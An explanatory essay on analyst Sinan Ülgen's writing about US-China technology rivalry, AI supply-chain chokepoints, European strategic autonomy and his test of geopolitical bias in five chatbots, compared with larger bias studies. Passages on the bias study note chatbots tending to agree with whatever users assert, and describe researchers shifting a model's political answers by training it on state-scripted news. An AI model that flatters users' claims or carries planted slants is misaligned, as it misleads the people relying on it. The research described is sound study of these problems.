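# Sinan Ülgen on US-China technology rivalry and the geopolitics of AI

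## Who is Sinan Ülgen, and what is the technology contest he writes about?

Sinan Ülgen is a Turkish policy analyst and former diplomat. He directs EDAM, the Centre for Economics and Foreign Policy Studies, a think tank in Istanbul, and is a senior fellow at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Some of his work is about the technology contest between the United States and China. It covers which of them leads in advanced chips and AI systems, who controls the materials and machines needed to make them, and what other countries can do if either government cuts off supply. He writes mostly from the position of those other countries, above all Türkiye and the members of the European Union.

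### Career and interests

Ülgen graduated from the University of Virginia in 1987 with a double major in computer science and economics, and took a master's degree in European economic integration at the College of Europe in Bruges in 1990, according to *Sinan Ülgen*, a biography from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel. He then joined the Turkish foreign service. The Carnegie Endowment's *Sinan Ülgen* lists his postings: the United Nations desk in Ankara (1990–1992), Türkiye's delegation to the EU in Brussels (1992–1996) and the embassy in Tripoli (1996).

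In Brussels he was on the team that negotiated the customs union between Türkiye and the EU, which took effect at the end of 1995. Under it, industrial goods move between the two without tariffs, and Türkiye charges the EU's tariff on industrial goods from the rest of the world but has no vote in setting it. The arrangement resembles the bargain he now sees in AI, where a country gains access to something it needs and accepts rules that others write. Ülgen (2026), in *From Trade Dependence to Geopolitical Leverage*, ranked Türkiye sixth among the EU's trading partners by importance to its economic security, and criticised the lack of progress in modernising the customs union.

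At EDAM his title is director. EDAM names Tacan İldem as its chairman, though the Carnegie and Bruegel biographies still give Ülgen that post.

Ülgen also founded Istanbul Economics and is its managing partner. The firm advises international companies on entering the Turkish market, political and economic risk in Türkiye, and regulation. Companies that buy such advice tend to gain from open markets and predictable rules, and Ülgen often recommends both. This is a reason to check his evidence carefully, though it does not show that a client shaped any of his arguments. Similar caution applies to his first long report on digital policy. An article by Ülgen (2016) ended with a notice that Carnegie Europe would launch the report at an event held in partnership with Microsoft, which has a stake in rules about government access to data.

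### His main texts on technology

- 18 January 2016: the Carnegie Endowment's *Governing Cyberspace*. Ülgen called on the United States and the EU to write international rules for cyberspace together, including norms on the export of surveillance technology and trade penalties for economic cyberespionage.
- 17 February 2022: Ülgen's *Rewiring Globalization*, on how governments could limit the harm that globalisation does while keeping the growth it brings.
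- 27 January 2025: Ülgen's *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, on the biases of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write.
- 15 June 2026: *From Trade Dependence to Geopolitical Leverage*, Ülgen's statistical study of the imports that leave the EU most exposed to pressure.
- July 2026: EDAM's *ABD'nin Pax Silica İnisiyatifi* ("The US Pax Silica Initiative"), which he wrote in Turkish with Ceyla Karabulut, an analyst at EDAM and a student at Georgetown University. Its subject is Pax Silica, the US-led coalition that aims to organise AI supply chains among trusted partners.

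Ülgen's work also includes shorter and joint pieces. Europe Inside Out, a Carnegie podcast, lists a November 2024 publication on the EU's economic statecraft by Rosa Balfour, Ülgen and others. In *How AI Is Reshaping the Global Order* (Momtaz, Ülgen and Winter-Levy, April 2025), he and fellow guest Sam Winter-Levy discussed the misuse of AI.

Ülgen's view of the United States became more negative between 2016 and 2026. In 2016 he treated the United States and the European Union as natural partners with enough in common to set the rules for everyone else. By June 2026 he was describing the United States as both Europe's main security partner and a growing source of risk to European supply chains.

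### The AI supply chain

Much of the contest is about physical things. In the EDAM paper, Karabulut and Ülgen trace AI's supply chain from mining to finished applications and find that a handful of firms or countries dominate many of the steps. They attribute this to high fixed costs, scarce expertise and economies of scale. They offer few figures of their own, so most of the shares below come from a report they cite, *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, published in November 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies.

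The chain begins with minerals such as silicon, cobalt, gallium, germanium and the rare earths, a family of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. China controls more of the refining than the mining. In *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts China's share at around 60% of the mining of magnet rare earths, above 90% of refining and almost 95% of the output of permanent magnets. The IEA finds that China also refines over 90% of the world's gallium, graphite and manganese. According to the IEA's 2026 review of critical minerals, the average share of the largest refining country, excluding rare earths, rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Rare earths became slightly less concentrated because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia.

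Refining on this scale lets China use export controls, which are government rules that forbid or license the sale of specified goods, software or know-how abroad. In April 2025 it imposed them on seven heavy rare earths, and some carmakers had to slow or temporarily stop production. That October China announced a wider version, which would also cover goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, though actual losses would depend on how strictly China applied the rules and how long stocks lasted. Some of the cost already shows in prices, with gallium selling in Europe for about five times what it costs in China.

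Chip design comes next, and the leading firm is Nvidia, an American company. Developers train most AI models on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out many calculations at once. Nvidia designs GPUs and pays other companies to make them. The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia has over 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI. Part of its strength is CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its chips, which rivals have to match along with the hardware. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design chips, mostly for use in their own clouds. Nvidia is less dominant in China, where one 2025 estimate put its share of the AI chip market at 54% and that of Huawei, the Chinese technology group, at 28%.

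Chip factories need lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The newest chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them. Nikon and Canon also make lithography equipment, but neither has managed to produce this kind. ASML's position is about as pure an example of a chokepoint as exists, meaning a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can cut others off. The Dutch government used this chokepoint in 2019 when, under American pressure, it withheld the licence ASML needed to ship one of these machines to a Chinese customer.

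Chip manufacturing is nearly as concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, does more than 60% of the world's contract chipmaking and holds around 90% of the contracts for the most advanced chips. The OECD puts its share of AI accelerators, the GPUs and other chips that run AI, at 99%. That figure is a 2024 claim by TSMC's own management, but independent estimates also indicate a high share. Samsung is a distant second, and Intel has begun large-scale production of advanced chips in the United States. Karabulut and Ülgen stress TSMC's location in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war or blockade there would hit AI developers almost everywhere, including Chinese ones.

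Their account leaves out two bottlenecks that the OECD covers. Engineers lay out chips with specialised design software, and three firms (Cadence, Synopsys and Arm) hold more than 60% of that market. AI chips also need very fast memory, and SK Hynix, a South Korean company, reportedly supplies over half of it. Both omissions matter for an argument about leverage, but memory matters more because it is another thing that a country other than the US or China could withhold.

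The finished chips go into data centres, and many AI developers rent that capacity through cloud services instead of building their own. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together have over 60% of the world cloud market. All three belong to American companies, which have also invested in AI developers. In November 2024, for example, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud as its primary training partner.

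Energy and water are the last stage, and no firm or country dominates them in the same way. The limits are local, because each new large site needs a grid that can carry the extra load and enough water for cooling. The OECD cites an estimate that training GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, took 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what San Francisco uses in three days. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have responded by buying stakes in energy suppliers or signing long contracts with them, and some of the money has gone into restarting nuclear plants.

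China is strongest in refined minerals, at one end of the supply chain, while American firms lead in chip design and cloud services at the other. Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies operate in between, and neither side can easily replace them.

### Strategic autonomy and middle powers

The practical worry for other countries is that a decision made in Washington or Beijing could block them. Strategic autonomy is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to act on its own decisions without depending on a power that could do this. Batteries show how hard that is. In the June 2026 study, Ülgen reports that China supplies 52.8% of the EU's imports of lithium-ion batteries, counting trade between member states as imports. Europe has battery factories, including Asian-owned ones in Hungary and Germany, but their supply chain still relies on Chinese patents, components and finished cells. Locating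 a plant in Europe therefore doesn't guarantee that an outside power can't stop its production.

Ülgen calls it unrealistic for Europe to make everything itself, and defines strategic autonomy as "disciplined governance of the power embedded in supply chains". In practice, he wants the EU to identify the few inputs whose loss would disrupt many industries and protect only those, through measures such as stockpiles, extra suppliers or support for domestic production. This definition is less demanding than the usual one, because a government could meet it and still depend heavily on foreign suppliers.

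A related term, technological sovereignty, means control over the technologies a society relies on, through ownership, production or enforceable rules. The EU presented a Technological Sovereignty Package in June 2026. In the South China Morning Post, Wang reported a Chinese academic's view that such sovereignty may prove an "illusion", because the real choice will be between American and Chinese products. The academic also urged Beijing to make its technology indispensable to markets like the EU. Chatham House, the London think tank, also considers complete independence in AI out of reach for countries other than the US and China.

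Many of these countries are middle powers, states with regional or industrial weight that cannot match the United States or China. Türkiye is the case Ülgen knows best. The country has rare earth deposits around Eskişehir and a defence industry that builds AI into drones and sensors, but it depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and high-performance computing. Karabulut and Ülgen therefore rule out full technological sovereignty as a realistic short-term goal for Türkiye.

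The label covers a mixed group, though. Brookings, the Washington think tank, applies it to Europe, Japan and South Korea. The EDAM paper adds Argentina, Australia, India, Kazakhstan and Norway. An earlier EDAM text, *Artificial Intelligence and Middle Powers* (2024), separates middle powers from small states such as Singapore, which can change course quickly. South Korea has a memory-chip maker that the whole industry needs, while Türkiye has nothing comparable yet, so advice that suits one may not suit the other.

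### The contest from 2018 to late 2026

- July 2018: the United States imposed tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods, and China retaliated.
- May 2019: Washington barred American firms from supplying Huawei without a licence.
- October 2022: the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment to make them.
- August 2023: China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium.
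- December 2024: China banned the sale of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.
- April 2025: China placed export controls on seven heavy rare earths.
- October 2025: China announced the wider rare earth controls.
- November 2025: China suspended the wider controls for a year, after a summit between Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.
- December 2025: the US State Department launched Pax Silica.
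- 23 June 2026: the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece signed up to Pax Silica, according to FGS Global's *The Silicon Curtain*, a consultancy's newsletter.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi met at the White House, as noted by Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*.
- 9 November 2026: China prolonged the rare earth suspension until January, in the account of AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).
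- Mid-November 2026: Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year, by the count of The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).
- 24 November 2026: China extended a pause in its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to 27 January 2027 but kept the ban on sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

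## What does he think the rivalry means for globalisation and for Europe?

Ülgen wants governments to keep globalisation but reform it. He thinks the rivalry between the United States and China makes this harder, because it pushes other countries to choose whose data and technology rules to copy. He later argued that Europe has good reasons to want its own AI. That argument is in some tension with a sharp criticism of Europe's turn towards self-reliance that he co-signed in 2022.

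### The 2022 diagnosis

*Rewiring Globalization* came out in February 2022, eight months before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The collection covers trade, data and technology, finance, tax and climate change. Ülgen wrote the introduction and the last chapter alone, the first chapter with Ceylan Inan, and the chapter on the EU with Richard Youngs, a Carnegie Europe colleague. Other authors wrote the chapters on China, India, Russia and the remaining regions, which may not reflect his views.

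Ülgen and Inan argue that globalisation made the world richer but spread the gains thinly, while the losses fell on particular industries and places. New technology, offshoring and cheap imports reduced demand for unskilled workers in rich countries. Owners of capital did better, partly because they can move their money abroad and most workers cannot move with it. Governments that want to tax companies more have to worry that the companies will leave. Poorer countries also resent that rich states wrote most of the rules on trade, finance and patents. Ülgen links anger in rich countries to the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016, and he fears for democracy as well as for trade.

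He is less clear about the cause. In the introduction he blames the insecurity of precarious workers mainly on technology and badly managed economic change, and only secondarily on trade. He repeated this in *Una perspectiva crítica sobre la globalización* (2022), an article written after Russia's invasion of Ukraine for the yearbook of CIDOB, a Barcelona think tank. But in the same article he says that trade with low-wage countries has begun to hurt less skilled workers in rich ones, as the economists Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson predicted. Both claims may be right, but they call for different remedies. If automation is the main cause, new trade rules will help less than support for workers at home.

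He also expected production to move away from China, because the pandemic had exposed the risk of building supply chains around it. He thought countries that could offer an alternative in their own region could benefit. Türkiye is an obvious candidate because of its customs union with the EU, although he doesn't name it there.

### Data and the two dominant powers

In the Carnegie Endowment's online edition of the study, Ülgen and Inan describe a data economy that favours whoever starts first, because innovation depends on processing ever larger amounts of data. Weak data rules helped American companies expand abroad and then Chinese competitors rise. By 2022 a few firms from the two countries had a near-monopoly. More than 100 countries had passed laws that regulate or forbid sending data abroad.

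Ülgen and Inan cite an estimate that the American trade deficit for 2015 falls from $763 billion to $390 billion once the calculation includes patents, software and similar assets. Countries that own such assets collect payments from everyone else, and Ülgen warns that developing countries could end up permanently paying them.

His last chapter compares three approaches to data. The EU lets data cross borders if privacy protections are strong enough. The United States wants data to flow freely to support trade and innovation, and opposes laws that require companies to store it locally. China claims sovereign control over data and has the world's most comprehensive storage rules, parts of which Nigeria and Tanzania have adopted. A country that sells to Europe has good reason to copy European rules. A small country that sets its own rules risks losing the big technology companies, which can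 easily afford to leave.

In 2022, Ülgen thought the rivalry affected other countries mostly through standards and market power. He and Inan warned of a "complete technological rupture" in an economy dominated by American and Chinese interests. This account is dated because it largely leaves out chips. A country can adapt to rules it dislikes, but it can't easily replace an advanced chip that a foreign government refuses to sell.

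### "Competitive globalism"

Youngs and Ülgen use this phrase for the EU's new approach. They write that the EU remains fairly open to trade, but many of its policymakers now see globalisation as a contest in which Europe must gain more than other powers, and no longer as good for everyone. The US-Chinese rivalry, Europe's shrinking share of world trade and the rise of populist parties at home pushed them towards this view.

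The evidence is mixed. The EU has more than 70 bilateral trade deals and uses many of them to press partners for stricter patent rules. In 2020 it set up a system to screen foreign investment, but by the end of 2021 the European Commission had recommended blocking or limiting only about 3% of more than 400 bids. That looks like a modest change compared with the talk of sovereignty.

The EU's technology policy changed more. The Commission fined Google €4.3 billion in 2018 and proposed two laws for large platforms, with maximum fines of 6% and 10% of a company's annual revenue. It also set out to build European capacity, aiming to attract over €20 billion a year of investment in AI. Youngs and Ülgen find the regulation more noteworthy than the capacity. They also hold the EU partly responsible for splitting the internet into regional models, and doubt that other countries will see a strategy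 so attentive to Europe's short-term interests as legitimate.

### A commission to sort the proposals

Ülgen ends the study by grouping reforms according to how far governments agree on them. They agree most on tax. By late 2021, 137 jurisdictions had joined a deal on taxing multinationals, which included a minimum corporate rate of 15%. Governments agree little on data, technology and climate policy. He finds two exceptions, privacy and the use of competition law against large technology companies, where Western regulators gave others a model to copy. Even the tax deal has since weakened, because President Trump declared in January 2025 that it had no force in the United States.

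His main proposal is a "high-level commission on globalization, development, and equity". The model is the Commission on Growth and Development, which a few governments, a private foundation and the World Bank backed in 2006. Its members had made policy in developing countries, and it published its recommendations in 2008. The new commission would fit together the many existing proposals, since specialists in trade, finance and technology tend to debate separately.

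The commission would be useful but probably not very powerful. A commission can help when governments lack a shared plan, but most of the obstacles Ülgen describes are conflicts of interest. Washington and Beijing, for example, disagree about data because they want different things. He doesn't say who would convene the commission or why either government would follow its advice.

### Two reasons for European AI

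By April 2025 Ülgen was describing Europe's needs differently. When the podcast host Rym Momtaz asked why the EU needed sovereignty over generative AI, and whether the United States wasn't on its side, he answered that "some of these technologies can be weaponized", especially AI. He then said Europe should want its own AI because whoever has the companies that produce the big AI tools keeps the revenue, and because AI has become closely tied to hard power at a time of geopolitical competition.

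Ülgen's revenue argument builds on his 2022 concern that developing countries would pay rent to the owners of digital technology. He now thought that Europe, though rich, risked something similar.

Ülgen's argument from hard power is less developed, because he did not explain how anyone would use AI against Europe. His research on the viewpoints built into AI models suggests one way, by influencing what people read and believe. When Momtaz mentioned Elon Musk's interference in the German election, Ülgen brought up Romania's election as well. The other guest, Sam Winter-Levy, described the most concrete mechanism, which is that Washington can refuse to export the most advanced AI chips because American companies design essentially all of them.

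Winter-Levy's point reveals a gap in Ülgen's case. If a European company trained a world-class model on American chips, Europe would keep the revenue, but Washington could still stop the company from growing. Europe needs successful companies to earn that revenue, but to be secure it needs supplies that no one can cut off, and those may be minerals or memory chips that bring in little money. Ülgen's 2026 definition of strategic autonomy, which centres on protecting a few critical inputs, serves security much better than revenue. The EU also put supply first when it decided to join Pax Silica, though Washington leads that group.

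### The quarrel with Washington over digital rules

Ülgen also explained in the podcast why EU rules anger the American government. European laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, serve several public goals at once, which makes them expensive to follow. European regulators also worry more about markets drifting towards monopoly, and he added that they press this concern harder partly because most of the companies are American. He thinks the Trump administration, with its friends in the technology industry, is especially sensitive to the cost.

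In his remark about nationality, he concedes part of Washington's complaint, and he had made similar remarks before. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Governing Cyberspace* in 2016, he wrote that Europe had largely failed to produce rivals to the big American internet companies, and that its governments were trying to at least make a profit from them. In 2022 he and Youngs noted that other powers saw protectionism in the EU's technology policy. He accepts that the rules serve real public purposes, but he also acknowledges commercial motives.

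Ülgen's proposed solution has changed more than his view of the problem. In 2016, he still wanted the United States and the EU to write the rules for cyberspace together. He saw the main divide as between liberal democracies and authoritarian states such as China and Russia, which put national security well ahead of privacy. In *Better Rule Making for Cyberspace Will Require Bridging the Transatlantic Divide*, Ülgen (2016) warned that the lack of common norms was already causing instability and conflict.

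He knew that the allies disagreed. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 had exposed the scale of American surveillance, and estimates of the cost to American companies ran from $22 billion to $180 billion over three years. Ülgen scored the prospects for agreement by subject:

| Subject | Likelihood of US-EU convergence | Global impact if they converged |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression online | High | High |
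| Internet governance | High | Medium |
| Cybersecurity | Medium | High |
| Cyberwar | Medium | High |
| Electronic commerce | Medium | Low |
| Online surveillance | Low | Medium |
| Cross-border data flows | Low | High |

These scores are his own judgement. The low score for data flows has held up well. He had hoped that a transatlantic trade agreement, the TTIP, would free data flows, but the two sides never concluded it. In 2020 the EU's top court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The high score for freedom of expression looks much less accurate now. Ülgen had thought agreement on this subject likely, but it had become a source of conflict by February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance used a speech in Munich to attack European governments for restricting speech.

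Microsoft supported the publication of the 2016 report and was a partner in its launch. In the report, Ülgen recommended freer data flows and a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic communications. Both would suit Microsoft, although many people with no connection to the company also favoured them.

### Huawei as a test

Europe's decisions about 5G mobile networks are a good test of his argument. Europe had two leading suppliers of its own, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. Both of Ülgen's reasons favoured excluding Huawei, which would have kept more of the revenue in Europe and removed a possible security risk.

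Ülgen and Youngs reported briefly in their EU chapter that most member states still allowed Huawei to supply the less sensitive parts of their networks but kept it out of the core, which manages users and directs traffic. Estonia, Poland and Romania were the strictest. France said it would not renew licences for operators that used Huawei's 5G equipment, yet approved a Huawei factory in its north-east. Germany passed a law in 2021 with a tougher test of suppliers' trustworthiness. Ülgen and Youngs took all this as a sign that the EU wanted more self-reliance. They did not recommend a ban or argue against one.

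Dempsey (2020), in *Judy Asks*, asked seven analysts about a ban on Huawei, and some of their answers suggest why governments hesitated. Ülgen was not one of the seven. Noah Barkin, then at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, wrote that Germany feared Chinese retaliation against its car industry. Lyu Jinghua, who later co-wrote the China chapter of *Rewiring Globalization*, cited a Huawei-funded report that credited the company with supporting 169,700 jobs in Europe. Lyu also predicted that a ban would lead to further American demands and eventually to two separate technology systems.

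Such a decision can change quickly. In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. It reversed this in July, after new American export controls cast doubt on Huawei's chip supply, and told operators to remove the company's equipment by the end of 2027.

Germany took longer. In July 2024 the government and the mobile operators agreed to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, from 5G core networks by the end of 2026. The operators have until the end of 2029 to replace critical management software from the two companies in the rest of the network, but the antennas can stay. The first deadline falls this month, and the second comes ten years after Washington barred American firms from supplying Huawei without a licence. Rühlig (2025), in *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited*, looked to the German experience for lessons on 6G, the next generation.

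The delay complicates Ülgen's argument. Within telecoms, a ban made sense for both revenue and security, but German carmakers had revenue to lose in China, which was a reason against it. Similar conflicts seem likely in AI, where Europe starts from a weaker position and the country it would offend might be the United States.

### Youngs, Barkin and Bradford

In 2025 Youngs, Ülgen's former co-author, argued for "tech citizenship" over sovereignty. This calls into question Ülgen's premise that Europeans need European control of technology. If the aim is to give citizens more say over technology, European ownership won't guarantee it, because a European company or government can also spy on people or mislead them. Ülgen could reply that in 2016 he called for a code of conduct on how governments obtain data from internet companies, and that in the podcast he urged people to compare the answers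 of two AI models and learn how to question them. But neither measure depends on who owns the technology, so they support Youngs's priority at least as much as Ülgen's.

When Ülgen speaks of Europe wanting its own AI, he assumes that Europe can decide together what to buy and what to give up. In 2020 Barkin thought the security case against Huawei was close to obvious, but he called a common European position "illusory" and doubted that governments could avoid choosing between the United States and China for long. He discussed European dependence again in a 2026 exchange with Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Ülgen's best answer is to aim for less, because governments may find it easier to agree on a handful of critical imports than on a whole industry, although they could not agree on 5G, which was a single product.

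Bradford is best known for describing the "Brussels effect", in which companies around the world follow EU rules because they want to sell in Europe and find it simpler to keep one standard. If that continues to work, Europe can have a good deal of control without owning the leading AI companies. Ülgen's last chapter in 2022 supports her view. He found that dozens of countries, including Canada, Israel and Japan, had aligned their privacy laws with the GDPR or based them on it.

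He would have to answer with the weaponisation argument. Rules bind companies that want to sell in Europe, but they help little if a foreign government orders those companies to stop selling there. This seems right to me for advanced chips, but it isn't decisive, because a government that cut Europe off would also deprive its own companies of one of their largest markets. Europe's buying power may therefore deter some of the threats Ülgen has in mind.

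## Do AI models carry the viewpoint of the country they come from?

AI models often carry the viewpoint of their developer's home country, but the language of the question matters about as much. Ülgen reported signs of both effects in *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence* in January 2025, and much larger studies have since found both. He also argues that governments could use chatbots to change how people see the world, but there is less evidence for that.

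### Ten prompts, five models

Ülgen tested two American models (OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B), a French one (Mistral 7B) and two Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao). Nine of his ten prompts were statements, and each model had to say whether it agreed. The tenth asked whether promoting democracy abroad should be a foreign policy objective. Because chatbots tend to hedge, he told the models to take a firm position. He compared the answers by reading them, without a scoring scale, and matched each model to a school of thought in international relations.

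Ülgen repeated the prompts in Chinese only for Qwen, because Doubao's English answers already showed so little nuance that he saw no need to test it again. In the podcast by Momtaz and colleagues, he spoke as if both Chinese models had changed their answers in Mandarin, although he had not tested Doubao in that language.

### NATO and Russia

The first of two statements about NATO and Russia was that Russia's concerns over NATO enlargement are valid. ChatGPT and Llama agreed, and Mistral agreed "to some extent". Doubao also agreed, but in terms close to Moscow's, saying that NATO had promised not to expand eastward and had treacherously broken its word. Qwen answered in English that the concerns were not entirely valid in principle, because sovereign states may choose their own alliances. In Chinese, it called them reasonable and cited the many Western invasions of Russia.

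Both American models conceded more to Russia than Alibaba's model did in English, the opposite of what the developers' nationalities would suggest.

The second statement was that NATO is a threat to Russia. ChatGPT, Llama and Mistral answered that NATO was not an inherent threat, though they described a complicated history. Qwen gave much the same answer and added that Russia's leaders might see NATO's expansion as threatening. Only Doubao described NATO as a threat on every level, from the military to the economic.

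Ülgen told Momtaz and colleagues that Llama had answered one question, which he thought was the one about NATO and Russia, as if it were the US government. His written comparison doesn't mention this when it discusses the NATO answers, but it gives a clear example on democracy promotion. Llama argued that the goal fitted American values, although the prompt had not mentioned the United States. A user in Ankara who asks a general question about foreign policy could therefore get an answer about American interests without noticing. But Llama didn't adopt an American viewpoint consistently. It condemned NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo so firmly that Ülgen compared its answer to Doubao's.

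### Chips for China

The models' answers on whether governments should curtail exports of advanced AI chips to China fit his argument better. ChatGPT's answer supported curbs for reasons that included American national security and the value of a technological lead. Llama's answer was very similar. Mistral's also supported curbs, but it cited Europe's technological leadership as well as America's. Doubao's answer opposed any restriction, citing free trade, and predicted that controls would only speed up China's own research.

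Qwen's answers again changed with the language. In English it advised caution but described a blanket restriction as excessive, while in Chinese it argued against trade barriers altogether. On Taiwan, the English answer allowed for American military intervention as a last resort, while the Chinese answer firmly rejected it. The two answers on democracy promotion nearly matched.

### How he gets from biased answers to state influence

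Ülgen first argues that models learn patterns from huge amounts of text, and that this text reflects the society that produced it. He thinks Qwen probably drew on English text for its English answers and on Chinese text for its Chinese ones. He is less sure how much of a model's viewpoint comes from the text and how much from its internal workings or code, which is one reason he wants developers to disclose more. He also cites ChatGPT's statement that its training data may bias it, but a chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence.

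Developers' choices matter too. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a company's home region affects which text it trains on, which languages it supports and how it moderates answers. Chinese law also requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains. This requirement may explain Doubao's answers better than its training text does. An earlier version of the study on creators' ideology divides Chinese models into internationally and domestically focused ones, a split similar to the contrast between Qwen and Doubao.

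A search engine might return 30 links of varying quality for the user to sift, while a chatbot gives one answer, which is easier to use and to accept. When Momtaz suggested that the chatbot simply summarises the links, Ülgen disagreed, saying that the models' answers come from the text they learned from. His description was only partly true in 2025 and is less so now that many chatbots search the web. But searching may not help much. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gave models access to state media articles and asked them about territorial disputes. With the articles, the models' answers differed more between languages, especially when the articles came from outlets aimed at foreign audiences.

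Ülgen concludes from this that models could become tools in a race between "democratic and illiberal regimes" to influence public opinion. At best this would be public diplomacy, and at worst disinformation. His worry overlaps with concerns about techno-authoritarianism, in which governments use digital technology to watch, censor or steer people, and export the tools for doing so. His writing on chatbots is about steering, and he discussed surveillance mainly in his 2016 work on cyberspace. He does not put all the blame on authoritarian states. Borrowing the term "cultural hegemony" from the Italian philosopher Antonio Gramsci, he argues that the values of technologically advanced societies, including American values, spread through AI to everyone else.

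### Problems with the study

Ten prompts are too few to establish a model's worldview, and Ülgen doesn't report asking any of them more than once. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day, so some of the contrasts he found may be due to chance. Ülgen himself recommends more thorough tests of consistency. His labels are also loose. For example, he calls Llama a realist, but it supported promoting democracy, which realists usually distrust.

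He also says that none of the five models based its answers on false information, which is too generous. Mistral cited the UN's definition of terrorism, although UN members have never agreed on a general legal definition. Doubao presented NATO's supposed promise not to expand as fact, although historians still disagree about what Western leaders promised. Both examples matter to his case because a slanted answer is more dangerous if it rests on a claim the reader can't easily check.

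Chatbots also tend to agree with whatever a user puts to them, which makes their bias harder to measure. A model that agrees that NATO threatens Russia might also agree that it doesn't. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested each statement along with its reverse. For example, they asked models whether a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and also whether it would do more to undermine stability than to preserve it. They scored answers from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American). A model that agrees with both versions scores +1 and −1, which average to zero, while a model with a consistent position keeps its score.

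This casts doubt on Ülgen's view that Mistral's answers reflect its European roots. Mistral differed from both American models on three of his statements. It agreed that the Kosovo intervention was legal, that the United States should fight for Taiwan if necessary, and that Israel may defend itself even if this causes a humanitarian disaster. Guey and colleagues found that a newer Mistral model agreed with statements more readily than any of the other ten models, and that it was neutral once they corrected for this. Ülgen may therefore have mistaken a general tendency to agree for a European viewpoint.

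### What larger studies found

The current version of Guey and colleagues' study covers five Chinese models, five American ones and Mistral's. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asked about seven topics in English and Mandarin and repeated each version 64 times, which gave 19,712 answers. All five Chinese models leaned towards China, averaging −0.75. The American models averaged +0.12 but ranged from −0.28 to +0.52, so they didn't all lean the same way. *Echoes of Power* (2025), an earlier comparison, put 50 questions to ChatGPT and DeepSeek and found that both reflected the interests of their home countries.

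The size of the gap depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dollar and BRICS | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
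| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |

Even the American models leaned towards China on the dollar. The Chinese models were neutral on technology on average, in contrast to Doubao's firm answer about chips. Another model from ByteDance, Doubao's maker, refused to take a side or stayed neutral 58% of the time in this test. A user might find these responses harder to recognise as bias than a slogan.

All 11 models moved towards China when answering in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 points. The average shift in Portuguese was only 0.12, so most of the Mandarin effect doesn't come simply from switching out of English. The developer's country and the language each explained about 9% of the variation in answers. Much of the rest came from differences between individual models and from chance. The study is limited because it tested one model per developer and made the models choose from fixed options,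 which people rarely ask them to do in conversation.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why language matters. The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with such articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that named certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread across the web before anyone collected it.

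The team then gave an older version of Llama extra training on state-scripted news. After just 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. According to Waight and colleagues' own summary, nine human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models also gave more favourable answers about a government in its own language where the press was less free. This last result is a correlation, and the researchers accept that each of their findings, taken alone, could have another explanation.

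Ülgen's guess about Qwen therefore looks sound, but it complicates his call for European AI. If state media can influence an American company's model through the web, they could influence a European one too, so owning the model is only a partial defence. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional, but they worry that governments will now have a reason to seek it.

Not all biases depend on a model's country of origin. CSIS, a Washington think tank, tested eight models for *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 and a small version of Llama tended to escalate conflicts, while Claude, GPT, Mistral and a larger Llama tended to reduce them. The two Llama models differed even though the same company made them.

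### Do the answers change anyone's mind?

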